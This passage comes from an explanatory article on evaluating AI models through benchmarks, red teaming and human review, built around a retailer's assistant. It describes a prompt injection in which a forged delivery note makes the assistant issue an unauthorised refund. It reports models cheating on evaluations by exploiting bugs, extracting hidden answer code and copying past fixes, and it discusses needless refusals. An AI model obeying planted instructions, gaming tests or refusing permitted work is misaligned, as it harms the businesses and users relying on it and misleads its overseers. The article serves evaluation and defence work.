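# Combining capability benchmarks, adversarial testing and human judgement in evaluating AI models

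## What each of the three methods asks of a model

Evaluating an AI model means finding out what it can do, how it behaves and what happens when people use it. Most of the models that developers now evaluate before release are large language models. These are programs, trained on very large collections of text, that respond to written requests with text and can often operate other software. A developer evaluates such a model to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what precautions. A company that builds a product on the model then has to evaluate it again for its own purposes.

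A program that finds lung cancer on a CT scan does one thing, and a hospital can check it against scans that doctors have already diagnosed. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* to explain why this older style of testing no longer suffices, because a general-purpose model has hundreds or thousands of possible tasks and nobody can write a separate test for each. Evaluators have come to rely on fixed tests, deliberate attack and human judgement, usually in some combination.

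### The three methods

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to measure what a model can do. The evaluator runs every task, applies the rule and reports a figure, often the share of tasks on which the model succeeded. Medical licensing questions are a familiar example, with answers that are known beforehand and scoring that needs no interpretation. Because the tasks stay the same, the evaluator can compare the model's results with those of last year's model or a competitor's. In its call for comments *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

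Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail or break its rules. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which the red pieces stood for the enemy. A red teamer tries an input, reads the output and adjusts the next attempt. The aim is to learn whether anyone can produce a given failure at all. One working attack shows that someone can, but not how common the failure would be among ordinary users, since the red teamer was trying to cause it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes the AI developer Anthropic as calling red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

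Human judgement is assessment by people who use the model, read its outputs or take part in a trial with it. They may be physicians with a scoring guide, or members of the public who fill in a questionnaire after using the model to plan a meal. They can judge whether the model's behaviour is acceptable and whether the other tests covered the right things. An answer key cannot be used for this second check because it is part of what needs checking. One form of human judgement is field testing, in which people use a system for ordinary tasks and researchers record what happens.

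In practice, the three methods overlap. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for developers, recommends checking a model during training against a dataset of hostile requests. The requests are adversarial, but the list is fixed and the output is a rate, so the test has the form of a benchmark. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues classify red teaming as expert human review because experts carry it out. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves red teaming out of its best-practice document for evaluators, though it acknowledges that some red teaming can be automated. It seems more useful to classify tests by what their results can support (a rate, proof that a failure is possible, a verdict on acceptability) than by who carries them out. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, a plan for NIST by Schwartz,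 Waters and colleagues (2024), takes roughly this approach. NIST later ran three kinds of test side by side in a pilot: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to induce risks, and field testing to examine good and bad effects under regular use.

### A customer-service assistant under test

Suppose a kitchen appliance retailer wants a language model to answer its customers' messages. The model can look up an order, explain the returns policy and pay refunds of up to $100. It must not give one customer's details to another, pay refunds outside the policy, or offer medical advice.

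The retailer's staff start with a benchmark. They take 1,000 old customer messages, write down the correct answer to each, and find that the assistant gets 948 right. When they split the results by topic, they find that it gets only 42 of the 60 messages about sale items right. Customers must return these items within 14 days instead of the usual 30. The wrong answers are fluent and polite, and they quote a real rule that doesn't apply. Someone who read 50 ordinary conversations would expect to find about one such mistake, and would need to know the sale policy to notice it. A red teamer would have little reason to look for these mistakes, because no safeguard has failed.

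Next the retailer hires a red teamer. She spends a morning asking for other people's addresses, but the assistant gives her none. Then she places an order and, posing as the store manager, writes a delivery note authorising a refund to a new card. When she asks about the order, the assistant retrieves the record, treats the note as an instruction and issues the refund. Google lists this technique, prompt injection, as an attack on a system's integrity, in which input lets a user cause unintended or unauthorised actions. Honest customers do not write such notes, so none of the 1,000 old messages contained anything like it, and a person reading ordinary conversations would not come across it.

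A member of the customer-care staff finds the last fault while reading transcripts from a small trial. A woman had written that the glass door of her new oven shattered and cut her son's hand, and she wanted to know how to return the oven. The assistant apologised, gave the correct deadline and offered to book a courier. The reply was correct by the answer key for returns, and it broke no rule, so a red teamer would have had nothing to report. The staff member sees at once that the assistant should have urged the woman to get her son's hand seen to and passed the case to whoever handles dangerous products. She also notices that none of the 1,000 benchmark messages mention an injury, because customers with an injury to report had always telephoned.

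Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues argue that health advice can be accurate but unsafe, or accurate and safe but useless if the patient cannot understand it or act on it. Their framework therefore has evaluators rate accuracy, safety and usefulness separately.

Once one method has found a fault, another can test for it. After the care worker has spotted the oven case, the retailer can write thirty injury messages into the next version of the benchmark and measure how often the assistant mishandles them. The red teamer can try variations on the delivery note, and the staff can turn the ones that work into a fixed test for later versions. The methods differ in which faults they find first, when nobody yet knows the faults are there.

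### Four things a release decision may turn on

The managers who decide whether to launch the assistant need to know several things that are easy to run together.

Capability is what the model can do when asked. The 948 correct answers are evidence of capability, at least for questions like those in the set.

Evaluators also need to measure what the model tends to do unprompted. Besides knowing whether the assistant can issue a $20 voucher, the managers want to know whether it gives vouchers to people who only asked where their parcel was. A test that requests the voucher cannot reveal this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI requires developers to consider "propensities" as well as capabilities. Its example is a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true. A model that can answer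 a question correctly may still invent an answer some of the time. To measure a tendency, evaluators have to watch many conversations in which nobody invites the behaviour, and hope that the model does not behave differently because it recognises a test.

Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters and restricted access. Adversarial testing supplies most of the evidence about how well they hold, but they can also fail by withholding permitted content, which attackers do not care about. NIST (2025) defines a guardrail as a requirement covering both what an application may share and what it must withhold, and counts a violation when the application releases prohibited content or holds back permitted content. If the retailer's filter against talk of weapons blocks a question about carving knives, the guardrail has failed by that definition, just as it would if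 the assistant gave out an address.

The last question is what happens when people use the model, such as whether customers act on its replies or give up and telephone. Schwartz and colleagues describe an output as only the first link in a chain. Evaluators also need to know whether anyone will see the output, how that person will interpret it, what they will do next and with what effect. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials from benchmarks by what researchers measure. In a benchmark they score the model's outputs against a fixed test set, while in a trial they randomly assign people to work with or without the AI and compare how the people fare. The retailer could give half its customers the assistant and the other half the old web form, then count how many problems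 each group got solved.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Schwartz and colleagues insist that performance and risk need separate measurement, because a system can excel at its intended function and still contribute to harm. Sometimes better performance even increases the risk. An assistant that follows complicated instructions more reliably is also a better tool for fraud if someone has got past its safeguards.

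### The model and the system around it

The refund attack worked because the assistant could read delivery notes and issue refunds. The red teamer could not have carried it out on the model alone, without the order database or refund tool. The model is only the trained program, while the system that customers use also includes the retailer's instructions, filters, tools and web page.

Testing the bare model can also turn up failures that the deployed system would prevent. A tester might get the bare model to approve a $5,000 refund, which the deployed system would never pay because its refund tool has a $100 limit. The customer might still have a screenshot of the promise, but that is a separate problem. Filters can also lower a system's score on the original benchmark by blocking questions that the bare model answers correctly, so the retailer cannot assume that the developer's scores apply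 to its own system.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that current red teaming concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the product, its users and the organisation behind it. They want a second, wider kind of red teaming that begins before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code that CSET describes, takes a middle course. It applies to providers of models, not of systems, but commits them to considering, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may integrate the model and the computing power available when it runs, since both can change how well the safeguards work.

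Tests of the bare model are still useful, because one model may be used in many products and its developer cannot test them all. The results also indicate how the model would behave if a filter broke or someone removed it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues accordingly start with a standardised evaluation of the base model, followed by a product evaluation that depends entirely on the use. The developer's published results describe one component of the product the retailer is about to launch.

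### Ready for a stated use

A model is therefore ready only for a particular use, by particular people, with a particular level of access. NIST likewise defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The same test results can support different decisions, depending on the users and the level of access. On the evidence so far, the retailer might sensibly let the public ask the assistant about deliveries, with the refund tool switched off. It might also let its staff use the assistant for returns, since they know the sale policy and can catch a wrong deadline. It should not yet let the assistant pay refunds to the public, and the handling of injuries needs work before any launch to customers.

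Besides tools, access includes who can use the model and how they connect to it. If the retailer let other companies connect to the assistant directly, without its web page and filters, the earlier results would not apply to what those companies were using. Under the Commission's code, developers run lighter checks, such as automated tests, at trigger points that may include a change in who can use the model or what it can do, and a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market.

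For the same reason, no single pass mark suits every application. An error rate of about 5% may be tolerable for delivery dates but unacceptable for advice about a damaged gas hob. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinical and development teams to set thresholds together for each application, according to its risks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August, likewise bases the assessment on an organisation's own objectives.

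### False alarms and false clearances

A test can lead to a wrong release decision in two ways. A false alarm reports a fault that the system does not have in its stated use. The bare model's $5,000 refund is one if the managers read it as money they stand to lose. So is a correct answer marked wrong because the answer key is out of date. Schwartz and colleagues note that an organisation may decide against deploying a system because of a risk that is not genuine. A false clearance is a clean result for a model that has the fault the evaluator was testing for. If the red teamer had stopped after her morning of asking for addresses, and a more patient attacker could have obtained one, her report of "no leaks found" would have been a false clearance.

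Whether a score that is too high or too low would wrongly clear a model depends on whether the evaluator wants the model to have the ability being tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that overestimating a model's abilities leads to hasty deployment and over-reliance, and that underestimating them leads to complacency and too little investment in safety. The retailer wants an assistant that can explain the returns policy, so an inflated score would wrongly clear it. A developer checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon would wrongly clear it if the score were too low.

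The oven case is neither kind of error. The benchmark contained no messages about injuries, so it could not give a wrong result about them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls this sort of omission a "threat-model coverage gap". A threat model normally describes who might misuse or attack a system, how and why, but the note uses the term more broadly, for the harms, attacks and settings that a benchmark covers. The gap is the difference between the people the benchmark's designers had in mind and the people who end up using the system. The note compares it to the exclusion of women from clinical trials, which could be sound for the patients they included and still provide no evidence about the others. The retailer's staff had built their test from messages from people who write in, but the assistant was about to serve people who used to telephone, so another thousand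 messages from the same archive would not have helped.

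## How a capability benchmark produces a score and what it leaves out

The retailer's assistant scored 94.8% on 1,000 old messages. To produce that score, the staff had to decide which messages to use, what instructions and tools to give the assistant, what counted as a right answer, and how to combine the 1,000 marks. A different choice at any of these steps could have changed the score without any change in the model. The managers will be tempted to overlook this and read the score as a measurement of how good the assistant is at customer service.

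For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The claim is whatever the makers conclude about mathematical reasoning. How well the score supports that claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. If a model can solve the word problems by recalling similar ones, a high score is weak evidence that it can reason.

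### From an ability to a set of tasks

Many benchmark makers start writing tasks before they have settled what they want to measure. About a fifth of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed did not define the phenomenon being tested, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were contested. One of their examples is "harmlessness", for which two teams could easily write tests that have little in common.

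*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are meant to. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree more closely with each other than with the ranking from a test of knowledge. Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, as rankings on tests of the same concept were only weakly correlated. Capability benchmarks tended to fail the second, with rankings agreeing about as well across concepts as within them.

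A weak correlation means that a buyer cannot substitute one safety score for another with the same label. Both tests may still be sound, since a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer might improve its published bias score just by training a model that reasons better.

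Once a benchmark's makers have defined what they want to measure, they choose a sample of tasks from a much larger number of possible ones. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The retailer's archive was also a sample of easily available material, which is why the injury messages were missing.

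Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task a model can handle. He is a commentator working from figures that companies chose to publish, so the size of the overestimate is uncertain. Some overestimate is plausible, because tasks that a program can mark are usually tidier than other tasks.

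### Prompt, tools and harness

Next, the model attempts the tasks, with as much help as the evaluator decides to give it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out what a model can do, and when it is weak, the score is too low. The required answer format can also lower the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the 2025 review required a structured format such as JSON, a strict notation for data, and a model that has the right answer but misplaces a bracket may get no marks.

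A benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, which puzzled the company's staff because the same model had completed commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they read some of the model's attempts and found two faults in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

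The staff switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The score measures the model's efficiency against a human baseline, not the share of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

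OpenAI had an interest in finding a reason for the low score, but ARC Prize has since measured a large effect of the same kind. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

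ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions. The other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. A comparison that spread after Astra's release set its 99.9%, achieved with those memory features, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had published this comparison itself. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

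### Marking the answers

The most common way to mark an answer is to check whether it exactly matches the answer key. Other benchmarks use human graders or an automated judge, which is an AI model that scores another model's outputs. For programming tasks, evaluators usually run the model's code and see whether it passes tests. Two audits by OpenAI have shown that this last method can go badly wrong, even though it seems objective.

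SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes every test in a set it cannot see. Some of the tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

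OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task hadn't mentioned. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix failed unless it happened to use that name. Another task described only one of the three bugs that the original programmer had fixed, but its tests covered all three.

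The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones its model kept failing. It comes to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may have been tasks that a competent programmer would also fail.

The second fault OpenAI found was contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which raises scores. SWE-bench's tasks come from public code that many AI developers use to train their models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another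 model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original material. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini supplied the description and the fix.

These two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a name that nobody could infer, it fails models that write a sound fix of their own and passes those that remember the original. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

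OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. For its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the set), while a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

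A "broken" task can therefore still be solvable. If 30% of the tasks had been unsolvable, no model could have scored above 70%. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Models could also pass without solving anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it caught some models copying answers from the project's record of past changes.

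### The average and its margin of error

Once every task has a mark, the evaluator usually takes the average. If p is the share of tasks the model got right and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew a fresh set of similar tasks. For a model that gets 80% on 500 tasks, it is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, which is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Evaluators conventionally report a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Here that is 3.5 points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

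Suppose one model gets 80% on a set of 500 tasks and a rival gets 83% on a separate set of 500 tasks of the same kind. Both scores have sampling error, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.5 points, only slightly less than the 3-point gap. Two equally good models would differ by at least 3 points about one time in five, so the result gives little reason to prefer the rival. Evaluators need four times as many tasks to halve the standard error.

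Scores for parts of a benchmark are even less certain. The retailer's overall score of 94.8% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, but the score on sale items, 42 correct out of 60, has a margin of about 12. The staff can be confident that the assistant is worse on sale items, but they can't tell whether it gets 60% or 80% of them right. (The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero.) Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

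If two models attempt the same 500 tasks, an evaluator can learn more by comparing their results task by task than by comparing their averages. Suppose the first model solves 400 tasks and the second solves 415. On most tasks both will succeed or both will fail, which doesn't help show which model is better. Suppose the results differ on only 25 tasks, of which the second model solves 20 and the first solves 5. If the models were equally good, each of those 25 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 250 tries. This is strong evidence that the second model is better. If instead the second model had solved 65 tasks that the first failed, and the first had solved 50 that the second failed, the averages would be the same but the evidence would be much weaker. Evaluators need the individual results to distinguish these cases.

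The standard error assumes that the tasks are independent, but SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, so a model that does especially well on one project's code may gain on dozens of tasks at once. It also assumes that the marks are correct, so a benchmark with a bad answer key can have a very small standard error.

### Cheating and saturation

Some benchmarks report a figure other than an average. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. It estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

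In June 2026 METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates of its horizon, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

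The three figures come from the same runs and differ only in how the attempts are marked, and METR considers none of them robust. Marking the attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Marking them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, although getting at hidden source code is itself an ability that a security team would want to know about. METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

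Even when models are honest, a benchmark saturates once the best of them solve so many of its tasks that it can no longer separate them or show how far their ability extends. METR's method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could say with some confidence that the model was good but could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

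METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Tasks like this help reduce saturation and the bias towards tidy problems, but people have to mark them, which makes scoring slower and less consistent.

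### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

Vague instructions, rigid answer formats, tests that demand unstated details and a harness that deletes the model's memory all make a model look weaker than it is. Contamination, tests that check too little and undetected cheating make it look stronger. Inflated scores are the main worry for a company buying a programming assistant, but a developer checking for a dangerous ability may wrongly conclude from a low score that the model lacks it.

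OpenAI uses results from coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench to track severe risks. When it first cleaned up SWE-bench, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* called for careful examination of the evaluations themselves, to avoid underestimating or overestimating performance in important risk categories.

If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of hacking, a developer using the original harness would have recorded 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while an attacker who turned on two settings could have reached 38.3% with the same model. When testing for harmful abilities, evaluators should therefore try several harnesses and give most weight to the highest result that holds up under scrutiny. It also makes sense to look at the top of the confidence interval, which for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The lower figure matters most when deciding whether to trust the model with a long job, and the upper figure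 when judging how much harm it could do unaided.

Time also limits elicitation. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release in September, tested it on five tasks and described the evaluation as preliminary. Once a model is public, its users have months to find better ways of working with it.

### What benchmarks do well, and how to repair them

Despite these faults, a benchmark is better suited than the other methods to checking routine changes. If the retailer rewrites its assistant's instructions one afternoon, it can run the 1,000 messages overnight and see the next morning which answers have changed. The run costs little, and a red teamer or a panel of customers would take longer and would not repeat the test in exactly the same way.

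Benchmarks are especially good for catching regressions, where a change that improves one thing damages another. Comparing results task by task works well because two versions of the same assistant will agree on nearly everything. A saturated benchmark can't show which of two excellent models is better, but it can still reveal a regression. If a model's score drops from 98% to 91%, something has gone wrong.

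Several of these faults have partial remedies. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately for skills that a benchmark requires but is not meant to measure, and letting a model retry when only the format of its answer was wrong. They also recommend wording the same question in several ways, since small changes in phrasing can affect a model's answers.

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the tasks private. OpenAI points to its benchmark GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. The independent auditor of SWE-bench Pro could find faults in the benchmark because the tasks were public. Outsiders can't check private tasks this way, so a buyer has to trust whoever holds them.

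Correcting a benchmark helps, but one round of correction may not be enough. SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected set in which three engineers had approved each task, yet at least 82 tasks still had serious faults. In most of these cases, someone found the problems by reading transcripts of what the models had done. OpenAI's staff noticed this way that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was deleting the model's reasoning, which they could not have learned from the score of 7.8% alone.

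Reading thousands of transcripts used to be impractical, but AI models can now do much of the initial reading. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged, and the engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. But the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the automated filter had selected, so they could not find faults in the other 445.

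## How adversarial testing is run and what it leaves out

Red teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last reply, so two of them given a week with the same model will try different things and may report different failures. They can find inputs that nobody would have thought to write down beforehand. But their results are hard to interpret without knowing who was searching, what they were looking for, what access they had and when they stopped.

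### From a threat model to a retest

The retailer's red teamer improvised for a morning. Suppose the managers now ask her for a full campaign. They first agree on a threat model, in which a customer with an ordinary account uses the chat window and the text fields on an order to seek a refund that the policy forbids. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a practitioners' guide with examples from cybersecurity, also starts with the threat model and bases the design of the test on it. The red teamer now knows to place orders and write delivery notes. She also knows not to test what a dishonest employee could do by editing the order database, because that is outside the threat model. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts overlook risks from insiders.

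The managers then decide how much access to give her. If she has only the chat window, she learns what a customer could do. If she can also read the assistant's instructions, or test the model with its filters off, she will find weaknesses faster, which partly makes up for having only days to test when real attackers have months. Developers run some evaluations with the standard safeguards disabled to see how the model itself behaves. Such tests can be risky, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need it.

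The tester stops when she has used up the attack budget, which might be five days, 2,000 messages and three customer accounts. Most of her attempts will be of a few kinds. She can give a false reason for a request or claim an authority she doesn't have. She can also put the request in a story, disguise it in another language, approach it in small steps over a long conversation, or plant instructions in a document that the assistant will read. She will often send the same thing again, because the model's replies vary. She needs a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. With refunds this is easy, because success means the money was sent.

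A tester's report should describe each working attack well enough for an engineer to repeat it, and state what access it required and how many tries it took. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track these findings, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems.

The retailer could fix the delivery-note attack by instructing the assistant to ignore commands in order records, or by changing the refund tool so that it pays only to the original card. The second fix is more reliable because it works even when the assistant follows the note's instructions. The red teamer then retests with the original note and variations on it, since a fix may block only the wording in her report. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from 13 November, separates tests of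 how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered that behaviour, according to Business Standard. A retest is the second kind, so she should run the same attacks on the old and new versions and change nothing else.

The staff should also rerun their benchmark. Suppose the fix stops the fraud but lowers the assistant's score from 948 to 921, because the assistant now ignores every delivery note, including honest customers' requests to leave a parcel with a neighbour.

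### Deciding whether an attack worked

*TACT-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that use tools, and its success rule resembles the retailer's. A conversation counts as safe if the assistant took no forbidden action and the database ended up as it should. An automated judge then decides whether the assistant explicitly refused the request. In a sample of 100 safe conversations, drawn from different models and kinds of attack, the judge found an explicit refusal in only 58. The benchmark doesn't count it as a refusal if the assistant got confused, failed to carry out the action or just passed the customer to a human agent. The distinction matters because an assistant that was too confused to pay a fraudulent refund may manage it after an upgrade.

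When the forbidden behaviour is a piece of text, evaluators have no database to check and usually rely on an automated judge. The judge's instructions affect the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces several sets of instructions. One set calls for a score from 0 to 10 and lists concerns ranging from animal cruelty and theft to political controversy and adult content. Another gives the judge only the behaviour the attacker wanted and the model's reply. A partisan answer about an election could fail under the first set and pass under the second, unless the attacker wanted a partisan answer.

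Evaluators can check a judge by comparing its labels with people's. For *TACT-Bench*, two annotators labelled the same 100 conversations without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with it 95% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two judges who each answered "refusal" at random 58% of the time would agree on about 51% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, and here it is 0.897.

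Agreement between automated judges is limited evidence that their verdicts are right. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used models from three companies to score the same replies for harm, and all three agreed on 87.2% of them. The two models whose overall harm rates the paper compares directly had nearly the same rate, at 78% or 79%, because their disagreements cancelled out. That might be enough for an evaluator who needs only the average, but the models may also share a blind spot, which their agreement would not reveal. For example, according to Business Standard's account of Anthropic's paper, a judge may pass a reply because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Judges may also favour longer replies, or models from their own developer. Anthropic therefore recommends checking them against human experts.

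### Refusals, useful and needless

Many evaluators count refusals instead of judging harm because refusals are easier to recognise. But a model can fail to refuse and still give the attacker nothing useful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) notes that such a reply may be incomplete or technically wrong, so harm judges may not rate it as harmful.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models on a common marketplace scam in which the seller asks the buyer for an upfront fee. Eight carried out the conversational part when asked, and recognising the scam did not reliably stop them. The models did better when judged by whether the buyer was harmed, because they often conceded. The paper recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money. This seems right for fraud, although a developer would still want to know whether its model agreed to take part.

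A refusal can also be the wrong answer. Anthropic gives the example of a model that declines every question about suicide, which would do well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without support. A good reply would be sympathetic and direct the person towards human help. For biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable harm. It recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones. Anthropic also asks for both measurements in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a research grant programme.

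Without the second measurement, a developer can lower its attack success rate to zero by shipping a model that refuses everything. Real filters involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the retailer is an attack, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages. The filter then blocks about 100 ordinary messages for every attack it faces. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacker could have done, but the managers can't judge it from the attack results alone. A system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards at release, can include both measurements. Anthropic published one in early 2026 with separate sections for harmful requests, benign requests and longer conversations.

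### Counting the attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour, and it depends on whether attacks are counted by attempt or by target. Suppose a red teamer tries each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times, and 50 of her 5,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 1%, but if the successes are spread over 32 of the requests, the rate per target is 64%.

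If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

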